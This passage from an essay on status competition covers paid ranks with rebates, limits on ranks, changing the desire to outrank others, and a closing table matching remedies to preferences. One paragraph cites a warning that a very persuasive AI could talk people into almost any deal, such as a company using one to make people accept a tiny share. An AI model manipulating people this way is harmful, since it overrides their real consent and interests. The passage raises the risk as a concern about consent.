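With the rebate, people who care a lot about rank in effect pay the others to take lower places. Without it, people spend more on outranking each other than they gain from having high ranks go more often to those who value them most.

The result changes if a few people value status far more than the rest, as company founders and heads of government may. Xiao proves that separate ranks can then give buyers a higher average benefit than a single free rank, even without a rebate. In one such case, their average benefit rises by a third, but the quarter who most value status gain while the rest lose.

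Limiting the number of ranks can also backfire. When valuations are evenly spread, a seller limited to one rank serves 42% of people. If the seller can offer any number of ranks, it serves half, and buyers as a whole are better off. A regulator who wants fewer ranks would therefore do well to require a free basic rank too.

Paid ranks with a rebate suit parties that differ in how much they care about titles. This arrangement doesn't help two powers that compare their wealth, because the payment would change who was ahead.

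### Changing the desire itself

People could also give up the wish to outrank each other. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that advanced technology might let people change their taste buds to prefer ethical food, and a similar change might one day weaken their concern for rank.

Rivals may each want the other to change first. This would be true of the two competing firms that earned nothing because each tried to maximise its lead. A firm that stopped trying to do this would gain if its rival continued, but lose if its rival had already stopped. An agreement to change together would need some way to check what people really want.

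Consent is another difficulty. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a very persuasive AI might get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. A company could use one to convince people that they didn't mind a tiny share. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the transaction. A change of desires would need at least as much protection, since someone tricked into one might not regret it afterwards.

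People who enjoy being ahead would mostly refuse to start judging themselves by things that don't depend on comparison. Others may not need to change, because they already do this. Nozick mentions enlightenment, which people can sensibly want as much of as possible, though it would be bizarre to want to have more of it than anyone else.

### Which term meets which preference

The table assumes that parties compare themselves with the others in the agreement and on the same measure, unless the term changes this.

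| Term | Wanting parity | Fear of falling | Fear of domination | Wanting superiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Met | Unmet for those now ahead | Mostly met while shares stay equal | Unmet |
| Equal shares of the growth | Nearly met if growth is large | Met for rank, unmet for ratio | Mostly met if growth is large | Met narrowly for today's leader |
| Fixed ratios | Unmet for those now behind | Met | Met only if today's balance is safe | Met for today's leader |
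| Caps on the largest holdings | Unmet | Unmet | Met if the cap is low enough | Met for one party, up to the cap |
| Tax on status spending | Cheaper to keep up | Mostly met among taxpayers | Unmet | Met for one party, at lower real cost |
| Separate communities | Met if members are equal and ignore outsiders | Met if members ignore outsiders | Unmet | Met for one party in each community |
| Many kinds of distinction | Partly met | Partly met | Met only if money can't buy control | Met if rivals value different things |
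| Rotating honours | Met over a full cycle | Unmet between turns | Met only if the honour carries no power | Met part of the time |
| Paid ranks with a rebate | Unmet, but low ranks get money | Unmet | Unmet | Met for the highest payer |
| Voluntary change of desire | No longer felt | No longer felt | Unmet, since the danger remains | No longer felt |
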